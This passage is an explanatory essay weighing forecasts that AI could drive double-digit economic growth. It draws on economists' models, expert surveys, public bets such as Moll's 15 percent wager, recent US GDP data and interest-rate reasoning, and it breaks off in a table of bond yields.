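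The 20 percent figure also looks too low. It came from a 2023 assessment of what language models could help with. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affected 14 percent of work tasks by mid-2026, with about eight years left in the ten-year period Acemoglu considered.

The 23 percent figure has held up better. Acemoglu took it from a study of when computer vision would cost less than the workers it replaced. General-purpose models are cheaper to adapt to new tasks, so more automation is probably worthwhile now. But Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI in only 10 percent of the instances where it could help. That means AI did about 1.4 percent of all work, compared with the 4.6 percent Acemoglu allowed for by 2034, even though he underestimated what AI would be able to do.

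Updating only the two outdated inputs doesn't change the conclusion much. If AI could affect 60 percent of tasks and saved 36 percent on each, but firms still automated only 23 percent of those tasks, the gain would be 2.7 percent over ten years.

The formula also cannot produce double-digit annual TFP growth over a decade, whatever is assumed about AI. Even if AI did every task for free, the total gain would be 53.5 percent, or 4.4 percent a year over ten years. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so Acemoglu's result provides little evidence about AI that can do most jobs.

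Acemoglu has since discussed the kind of intelligence AI companies are building in a series of posts that Gans (2026) collected and answered in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu calls the capabilities of current models impressive, but suspects that the companies are creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He thinks people confuse intelligence with pursuing goals autonomously, which even plants and insects can do. If he is right, AI could excel at difficult problems and still adapt poorly to ordinary workplaces, which would keep adoption slow.

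### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" on the technology and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They show that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion with innocuous-looking numbers. They disagree with AI executives about the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy, and Moll has bet money on it. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline than 10 percent, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

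In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. AI quickly automates work across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the first, second and fifth are likely to hold or fail together, because AI that could automate research would probably be good at many other jobs too.

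### How quickly would firms automate?

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* A technology that eventually triples output would raise output by 11.6 percent a year if it spread in ten years, but by only 2.9 percent a year if it took 38 years, as electricity did.

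In his 2021 review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones gave two reasons to expect delays. The first is that fast growth makes equipment and skills obsolete. The move from horses to airplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and left little use for stables and coach drivers. Another leap of that size would leave little use for airplanes and pilots. The second is political resistance from people who own the old equipment or have the old skills. Most of the world's people live in countries that haven't fully adopted existing technology, often because of how those countries are governed.

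Jones was arguing against growth of 30 percent, at which productivity doubles every two and a half years. His point about equipment is weaker against Amodei's figures, because at 10 percent growth output doubles in about seven years, and firms already replace many of their computers and vehicles that often. The political objection applies at either rate.

Davidson replied that AI could provide expert medical, legal and business advice without much new infrastructure. Where the law requires a licensed professional, AI could do most of the work and the professional could approve it. Places with looser rules would prosper, and others would copy them. AI could also coach less skilled workers on the job.

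AI reaches users through computers and networks they already have, whereas factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. But firms still have to reorganize their work, and somebody has to be responsible for the results. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026) that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. One likely bottleneck is checking AI's work. Nobody needs to verify a spreadsheet's addition, but a lawyer has to read a contract that AI drafted. Checking should take less time as AI becomes more reliable.

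### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could take jobs in industries where productivity has grown. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

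Automated goods can shrink as a share of spending when they get cheaper. Slow-growing services then make up more of the economy and pull average growth down. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, presents a model in which this mechanism keeps growth steady even though automation never stops.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between the goods people buy. Suppose AI automates half of the economy, measured by spending, and output grows 20 percent a year in that half and 1 percent in the rest.

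| Years after automation | GDP growth, elasticity 0.5 | GDP growth, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 17.1% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the automated half shrinks to 15 percent of spending after ten years, and growth falls below 4 percent. With an elasticity of 2, people switch so much of their spending to automated goods that growth rises instead.

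Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast with Trammell, Imas said economists lack data on how consumer demand responds to price, and called for a "Manhattan Project for data". Past technologies mostly fit the first column, as the falling shares of farming and computing show.

Davidson conceded that Baumol effects would eventually make AI's services less important to GDP, but expected large gains first. The table partly supports him. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, the economy would be 88 percent larger after ten years, compared with 22 percent at normal growth. That averages about 6.5 percent a year, above Moll and Imas's baseline but well below 10 percent.

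### What would stay expensive?

Moll and Imas name three things that could keep attracting spending without being fully automated: messy jobs, relational goods and scarce physical inputs.

A messy job combines many kinds of work. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) describes research by the economist Luis Garicano and colleagues that treats jobs as bundles of tasks. Some bundles are easy to split. If a translator's work consists of separate documents, an agency can give most of them to AI and hire fewer translators. A construction manager orders materials but also settles arguments on site and answers for accidents, so a firm that automates the ordering still needs the manager.

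Software seems to fall in between. Oettl cites a Federal Reserve study that found about 500,000 fewer coders than earlier trends implied. The number of coders was still growing, but much more slowly, and early-career developers fared very differently from senior ones.

A reader of Garicano's newsletter, Silicon Continent, objected that his argument applies only to "a frozen version of the technology". The criticism is fair if AI learns to do all the tasks bundled into a job. A construction firm wouldn't need a human manager if AI could settle disputes and the law let the firm's owners take responsibility for accidents.

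Relational goods, such as live performance and personal care, are those people value partly because another person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects them to take a growing share of spending as basic goods become cheap. He compares this with the shift that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms. More spending on relational goods would preserve jobs but slow growth, because a person can give only so many hours of attention in a day. It is unclear how much people will pay for a human provider once an excellent machine costs almost nothing.

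Physical inputs remain scarce because AI can't create them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI could provide unlimited entertainment on screens, but not land or natural resources. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which replace the driver. Adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Improving travel enormously would require inventing a much faster kind of vehicle.

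The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the resources we currently use couldn't support a world economy about 30 times as large as today's. The economy would reach that size in a century at an ordinary growth rate of 3.5 percent a year, and in 36 years at 10 percent. This is a strong argument against making 30 times as much of everything in the same way, but a weaker one against growth from better products or new sources of energy, which AI might help develop.

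### Who would buy the output?

CNN asked how people without jobs could buy the output Amodei forecasts, which is an old question. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, argues that an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines take most jobs, because too few people could buy its products. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, adds that the owners of AI may not make up for the lost spending, because they may already have most of what they want.

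The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a model in which this can cause a slump if wages are slow to adjust and governments and central banks don't respond. Sales weaken, so firms invest less, and output falls even though the economy can produce more.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the labor share falls 15 percentage points. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40, consumption falls by 7.5 percent of GDP, and investment would have to rise by the same amount to make up for it. But the scenario already requires extra investment of about half of GDP. If firms were building data centers and power plants on that scale, the economy would have too little saving rather than too little spending.

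Weak demand is therefore a bigger danger once the investment boom ends, or if firms never start investing because they doubt they will have customers. Governments could help by cutting interest rates or giving people money. The risk of weak demand also helps explain why Moll and Imas think AI differs from adding a million workers to the economy. New workers spend their wages, whereas the income from AI goes to its owners.

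In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a response to Anthropic's scenarios, Cambridge economist Diane Coyle writes that most studies estimate how much AI will raise productivity, and few cover what people will want the extra output for. A law firm that can draft ten times as many contracts gains little if its clients need no more contracts than before. New technologies have often created demand that nobody foresaw, so this gap doesn't show that growth will be slow, but a forecast of 10 percent growth should include some idea of what people will buy.

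### Could cyberattacks undo the gains?

AI that can write software can also find ways to break into it. Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that AI that can do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer is either already here or less than five years away. He named attacks on the electric grid and the financial system as dangers.

An attack would have to be enormous to cancel a year of 10 percent growth. Stopping a tenth of the economy for a month would reduce annual output by 0.8 percent. Stopping all of it for almost five weeks would cancel the year's growth. The NotPetya malware of 2017, one of the most expensive attacks on record, did about $10 billion of damage, or 0.01 percent of world output.

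The indirect effect could be larger. After a few serious attacks, banks and utilities might keep AI agents out of their systems, and governments might restrict the most capable models. Either would slow adoption. AI can also find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them, so this is probably the least important of the five conditions unless attacks become frequent.

### Does growth depend on automated research?

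Benjamin Jones doubts that AI can speed up research enough for explosive growth, partly because experiments take time. If testing an AI's theories required a larger particle collider, for example, building one would take years.

Part of his argument is out of date. He wrote in 2021 that he didn't see machine learning coming anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions. AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming contradicts that view. His point about experiments doesn't depend on how intelligent AI is.

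World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* is more optimistic. Its main model assumes there are no weak links, but it argues that fast enough automation could overcome them. It adds that the acceleration may take many decades when the feedback is only just strong enough, so its result doesn't contradict what Moll and Imas say about the next 15 years.

Moll and Imas may be wrong to treat explosive technology growth as essential. Growth reaches 15 percent in Anthropic's model with almost no contribution from its research equation, and Korinek and Suh's model of full automation sustains 18 percent growth without improvements in technology. In both models, the growth requires huge amounts of investment instead.

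### What other economists have told the AI industry

American growth slumped after 1970, but Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s predicting, with apparently good reason, that it was about to double. More people were going to university, computers were making calculation cheap, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. The comparison is a good warning against inferring fast growth from impressive technology, but it is less useful for judging AI that replaces workers altogether, since the computers of the 1970s couldn't do that.

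The Next Web's *AI won't restore an era of rapid growth* reports that Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI won't bring back rapid growth, though he has suggested it could help bring about a four-day week. These views are compatible because people who use higher productivity to work less add less to GDP. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, is more hopeful. He thinks AI "may well ride to the rescue" of growth but will take time to show up in the figures.

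Some prominent growth economists take the possibility of much faster growth seriously. *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of Charles Jones's article on AI and the economy, describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth and another in which growth continues much as before. Jones considers both possible over the next 25 to 30 years and expects something in between. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the economy's weak links. Jones joined Anthropic as a paid employee in June, while on leave from Stanford, and is a co-author of its economic model. The company first contacted him about a job after he had finished the article.

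### A disagreement about AI or about economics?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts AI executives' expectations with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output will be about 4 percent higher by 2040. That estimate comes from the version of their model based on past trends. It is a reasonable forecast if AI resembles earlier automation, but it can't refute Amodei's prediction of far more capable AI.

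Acemoglu's estimate has the same limitation. It assumes that AI will do less than 5 percent of the work in 2034. Potlogea and Ho get growth above 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of useful tasks. Their model is probably too optimistic about investment, but much of the gap between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do.

Executives often infer how fast the economy will grow directly from what they expect AI to be able to do. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed how everyone works. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory. Economists can make the opposite mistake and expect too little growth, since two percent has been normal throughout their careers.

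Discussion has not brought the two sides much closer. A skeptic writing in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they remain far apart even when they have incentives to agree, and suggests that they start from different assumptions about how the world works. In an earlier Asterisk debate, *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that growth had already accelerated after the invention of farming and again with industry. His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, warned that growth models become less reliable the further they move from the conditions economists built them to explain. That should make people less certain about whether 10 percent growth will happen.

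### Which objections survive if AI can do every job?

If AI and robots could do every job, including physical ones, for less than people cost, workers in messy jobs would no longer be safe from automation. Acemoglu's figures for exposure and profitable automation would both approach 100 percent. Adoption would probably speed up too, because new firms staffed by machines could undercut slower ones. Laws could still stop these new firms, and political resistance might grow, since nearly every worker would have a reason to object.

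People might still prefer human performers or carers. That preference would eventually end a growth boom, but wouldn't prevent it. If such human services began at 10 percent of spending and grew 1 percent a year while everything else grew 20 percent, GDP would initially grow 18 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between these services and everything else, GDP growth would stay above 10 percent for about 13 years.

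Land, energy and construction time would also still limit growth, though in the models with full automation, growth of 10 or 20 percent is often possible despite such limits. Whether companies could find buyers would depend on how governments distributed the income. Cyberattacks could do more harm in an economy that ran entirely on software. Slow experiments would matter less, because growth could come from building more of the existing kinds of machines.

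Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy in 2080 or 2100, so they could accept all of this and still be right about the next 15 years. They would be wrong if such machines arrived around 2030 and factories could soon produce them in huge numbers.

Even if AI automated all work, GDP growth might not reflect the change. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell points out that a new product adds little to measured growth when it arrives because there is no earlier output to compare it with. If people kept moving their spending to new inventions while production of older goods barely rose, measured growth could stay low despite major technological advances. Trammell doesn't consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation, but thinks people underestimate it.

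## What do expert forecasts and public bets show?

Most economists who have published estimates expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Prominent AI insiders have predicted growth of as much as 30 percent. In the most detailed survey so far, AI specialists' forecasts were much closer to the economists', even when researchers asked them to assume that AI would soon outdo people at most kinds of work.

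### Cunningham's collection of forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects predictions for 2025 to 2035. Most of the economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most of the AI insiders give figures of 3 to 30 percent. Cunningham concluded that the two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace human work. If he is right, further progress in AI should lead the economists to raise their forecasts.

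His list gives each forecast as extra growth per year, but the original forecasts measure different things. The table shows some of the originals, including those from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Forecast | Listed as | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
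| Acemoglu | +0.07 | US total factor productivity over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | +0.15 | US GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 |
| IMF | +0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 | US output per worker in the decade after widespread adoption |
| BIS | +2.5 | GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, if AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Korinek and Suh | +18 | Total growth with full automation |
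| Epoch AI's GATE model | +30 | Total world growth by 2035 on default settings |

The last two figures are for total growth, so AI's contribution is two or three points lower. More importantly, they are model results, not forecasts. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The low estimates also agree partly because they share inputs. The IMF's economists used almost exactly Acemoglu's figures for the tasks AI can affect, the share of those tasks worth automating, and the cost saving. Penn Wharton used the same 23 percent for the share worth automating. If Acemoglu's figures are too pessimistic, that error carries over into the IMF and Penn Wharton estimates.

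### What people expect if AI progresses rapidly

Asking all the groups the same question gives a better comparison. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest in AI policy.

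Participants forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They first gave their actual expectations, then made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today, though firms may not have adopted it yet. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

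| Median growth forecast | 2025–2029, actual expectation | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, actual expectation | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast comes near 10 percent growth. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent in the late 2040s. The median AI expert saw the same chance of growth above 9.3 percent, and some AI experts predicted growth well above 10 percent.

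The economists took AI into account. Their forecast of 2.5 percent growth for the late 2040s is about a percentage point higher than the two official projections Karger and colleagues compare it with. They also expected people to use AI in 62 percent of working hours by 2050 if it progresses rapidly, so slow adoption can't be their only reason for expecting modest growth. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The most optimistic fifth of respondents tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything else.

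The survey gives little support to Amodei's prediction of high unemployment. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected unemployment of 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050, and AI experts expected 8 percent in 2050. But economists also expected the share of adults who have or are looking for a job to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050, which means many people would leave the workforce without counting as unemployed.

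### Do beliefs about AI explain the disagreement?

Economists and AI experts disagree more about growth when both assume rapid AI progress. Their expectations for the late 2040s differ by half a percentage point, but their forecasts assuming rapid progress differ by 1.8 points. If Cunningham were right, they should agree once they assume the same AI progress.

Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029. About 80 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how far AI would progress.

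That result doesn't fully refute Cunningham. The median economist expected growth of 2.0 percent with slow progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, so changing an economist's mind about AI progress changes the forecast little. It would change the forecast far more for somebody who thinks powerful AI would bring 10 percent growth. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people who assume it may be imagining very different AI systems. But the survey shows that persuading economists to expect much better AI wouldn't be enough to make them expect 10 percent growth.

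### The years the survey leaves out

The survey's biggest weakness is that it had no question about growth from 2030 to 2044. In the rapid scenario, AI reaches its full abilities by the end of 2030, after the first forecast period ends. If the economy then doubled during the 2030s and growth returned to normal, 2.5 percent could still be the right answer for both periods. Yet Amodei's dates imply a boom in the 2030s, and Moll and Imas argue against one.

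A five-year average can also hide a late acceleration. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth is 15 percent in the last year but would average about 7.6 percent over 2025–2029. That average is still well above 5.5 percent, a rate that the median economist thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding if AI advanced rapidly.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Asked directly, the public forecast 2.4 percent growth for the late 2020s, whereas Korinek and colleagues got 5.3 percent for 2030 by asking Americans about AI and putting the answers into their model.

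Opinions about AI have also changed since the survey began. In February 2026, a separate panel run by the institute gave rapid progress higher odds, though its economic forecasts were about the same. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, and people who work in AI industry and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in June and July the panel also forecast growth outside the United States. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5 percent in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more.

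For developing countries, the median was close to 6 percent, compared with actual growth of 4.4 percent in 2025. So these experts expect AI to add more to growth in rich countries than in developing ones, while Amodei expects it to add more in India. Some argued that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poorer ones could no longer use it to catch up.

### Other polls of economists

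The *Financial Times* published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe in October 2026. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, 54 percent expected AI to significantly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all G20 economies over the next ten years. However, a "significant" gain could mean half a percentage point a year.

The Kent Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would substantially increase growth in income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Most were uncertain how large the effect would be, according to Karger and colleagues. Acemoglu began his answer with "Huge uncertainty". Neither poll included a question about 10 percent growth.

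### Moll's bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Ben Moll and four other people bet on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The bet has three parts:

| Expects 15 percent growth | Stake | Doesn't expect it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
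| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if output per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached in any quarter a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They win as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes such a figure, and later revisions don't change the result. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has to set money aside, so payment depends on each person's reputation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

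The bet may have grown since then. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) repeats an account by the economist Arnold Kling that puts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. In that account, Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, twice the August amounts. The original terms don't mention Patel or Hanson.

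The bet's 15 percent threshold is so high that MacAskill would lose even if output per person grew 10 percent every year through 2033, a result that would make Amodei's forecast look excellent. Even the last year of Anthropic's extreme scenario, when GDP grows about 15 percent, would be close to the threshold. Moll's bet is therefore safer than the claim he makes with Imas, that growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), an economist's Marginal Revolution post giving the terms, sides with Moll.

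### What do the odds imply?

MacAskill risks $1 for every $4 he could win, so he breaks even on average if the chance of 15 percent growth is 20 percent (0.2 × $4 = 0.8 × $1). Someone who cares only about expected winnings would take his side if they thought the chance was higher than that, and Moll's if they thought it was lower. The 20 percent figure is therefore not either side's forecast. A handful of people negotiated the odds on social media, so the odds carry much less information than a price in a large market.

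It is also misleading if money would be worth less in a world of explosive growth. Suppose a dollar in that world is worth v times as much to its owner as a dollar in a normal one. The break-even probability becomes

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after explosive growth, compared with normal | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11 percent |
| The same | 20 percent |
| Half | 33 percent |
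| A quarter | 50 percent |
| A tenth | 71 percent |

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. On that assumption, one year of 15 percent growth would raise the break-even probability only slightly, to about 22 percent. But such a year would probably be part of a longer boom, and people who own shares in AI companies might become several times richer. If they expected to be four times as rich, they would take MacAskill's side only if they thought the chance of explosive growth was at least 50 percent. Moll's side would then be attractive even to someone who put the chance at 40 percent. Adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't solve this, because the winners would be richer in real terms.

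The effect can also go the other way, because a person who lost their job to AI might value the money more than they do now. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, so their value depends on how much good that charity could still do after explosive growth. The bet shows that some people on both sides are willing to risk money, but we can't infer from it how likely 15 percent growth is.

Other people have made similar bets over longer periods. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, describes a $5,000 bet on whether the world economy will change dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan decides the outcome by judging what output really was,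 "conceptually, as opposed to officially". He can therefore count AI's effects even if GDP statistics miss much of them, whereas Moll's bet relies entirely on official figures.

### Whose forecasts deserve more weight?

Forecasting AI-driven growth requires knowing how new technology has affected output in the past, which economists know more about, and what AI systems can do, which AI researchers know more about. Debate hasn't done much to combine the two kinds of knowledge. In a 2022 tournament that Asterisk describes, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts whether the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 5 percent chance and the median AI expert 25 percent. After the two groups read each other's arguments, with prizes for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median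 fell to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' stayed at 25. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each on the disagreement over AI and still didn't converge.

Each source also has a selection problem. People in the AI industry who expect ordinary growth have little reason to write essays about it, so Cunningham's insiders are probably more optimistic than their colleagues. Karger and colleagues avoided this by inviting researchers and engineers from AI companies at random, but only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers most convinced that AI is about to transform the economy may have been too busy to take it. The sample included only 27 industry employees, and just two of its economists came from the group that included Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The results are good evidence that Amodei's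 figures aren't the consensus among AI specialists, but weak evidence of what the industry as a whole expects.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI-driven growth booms, because there has never been one. Most superforecasters earned the name by predicting geopolitical events, usually no more than a year or so ahead. Success in predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting growth either. Caplan concedes that he will probably lose an earlier bet about AI to Barnett, but losing it would show only that Barnett was right about the technology.

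## Do output data, interest rates and company spending point to such growth?

US output has grown at about its normal rate over the past year, although the latest quarter was strong. Long-term interest rates are much lower than they would be if investors were confident of a boom. AI companies are investing heavily, but at least one leader who expects transformative AI within a few years won't risk his company on that timing.

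### Growth so far

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Second-quarter growth was 2.2 percent, revised up from 1.5 percent in the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). That earlier release put first-quarter growth at 2.1 percent.

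Quarterly growth has been uneven, at 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Over the four quarters to September 2026, the economy grew about 2.2 percent. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, which uses data published so far, estimates growth of 2.9 percent for the current quarter (Chinn 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*).

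Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That figure will probably be revised up because it predates the upward revision to GDP. Over the full year, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is slightly below the average for private business since 1948, although chairman Kevin Warsh called productivity growth "strong" in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

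Federal Reserve officials don't expect growth to change much. In September, their median forecasts for GDP growth were 2.3 percent in 2026, 2.4 percent in 2027, 2.2 percent in 2028 and 2.0 percent in the longer run, according to RYT9's *เฟดเพิ่มคาดการณ์ GDP สหรัฐ สู่ระดับ 2.3% ปีนี้* (2026). They had raised the 2026 and 2027 figures by only a tenth of a percentage point from their previous forecasts.

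These figures can't yet rule out a boom around 2030, because even in the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, AI adds only about 0.4 percent to productivity between mid-2026 and January 2027.

### Building data centers and using AI

Building a data center adds to GDP even if no one later finds a good use for the AI it runs. Using AI adds to GDP when firms produce more with the workers and equipment they have. Amodei and Musk are forecasting growth from using AI, but much of AI's visible effect on output so far has come from building data centers.

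The construction boom also adds less to US output than its cost suggests, because imported equipment doesn't count toward US GDP. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), the AI buildout supported robust growth in business investment in the first half of the year but also led to strong imports of high-tech equipment. In the third quarter, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew 5.8 percent, faster than GDP, while imports rose and exports fell.

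Investment spending raises growth only while it is increasing. Suppose spending on data centers rises from $400 billion to $700 billion in a year and half of the increase goes to imports. That adds $150 billion to US output, or 0.5 percentage points of growth. If spending stays at $700 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to $400 billion, it subtracts half a point. Spending on American-made buildings and equipment would have to rise by $2.4 trillion in a single year to lift growth from 2 to 10 percent on its own.

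Productivity is a better sign of AI use, but investment can also raise output per hour, because workers with more equipment produce more. Total factor productivity removes that effect, though the official figure comes out only once a year.

AI companies' sales, another measure of how much people use AI, have been growing very fast from a small base. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, to roughly $10 billion. OpenAI's grew about threefold a year, from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. The two companies' combined revenue in 2025 was about 0.1 percent of US GDP. The benefits to customers could be several times larger than that and still be hard to find in national statistics for 2025.

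### Musk's deadline

Musk forecast that double-digit growth would arrive between late December 2026 and late June 2027. Output rose about 1.1 percent in the latest quarter, the fastest since he made the forecast, but a 10 percent annual rate requires 2.4 percent a quarter.

One such quarter would be enough on the most generous reading of his post. Only the first two quarters of 2027 fall almost entirely within the window, so the official estimates for them should show whether he was right by about the end of July.

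A stricter test is whether output in the second quarter of 2027 is 10 percent higher than a year earlier. If growth in the current quarter is 2.9 percent, the economy would then have to grow at an annual rate of about 17 percent for the next two quarters. It grew that fast in 1943, at the height of wartime production. There is no sign in the data that this is about to happen. Musk's later guess of about 4 percent growth in 2027 is much more plausible, since the economy would only have to keep growing at nearly its latest pace.

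### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

If most people expected to become much richer, real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, would rise even before the growth appeared in GDP. People would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so there would be many borrowers and few lenders. A young doctor who expects her income to quadruple, for example, may borrow to buy a house now.

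Economists express this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + η × growth in consumption per person

As in Korinek and Suh's model, η measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If impatience is 1 percent and η is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. If η is 2, the same growth rates give real interest rates of 5 and 21 percent.

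Investors are uncertain about growth, and they don't expect a boom to begin at once. Suppose consumption per person grows 2 percent a year for ten years. After that, it either continues at 2 percent or grows 10 percent a year for 20 years. With impatience of 1 percent and η of 1, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would have these real yields:

| Chance of the boom | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
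|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.6 percent |
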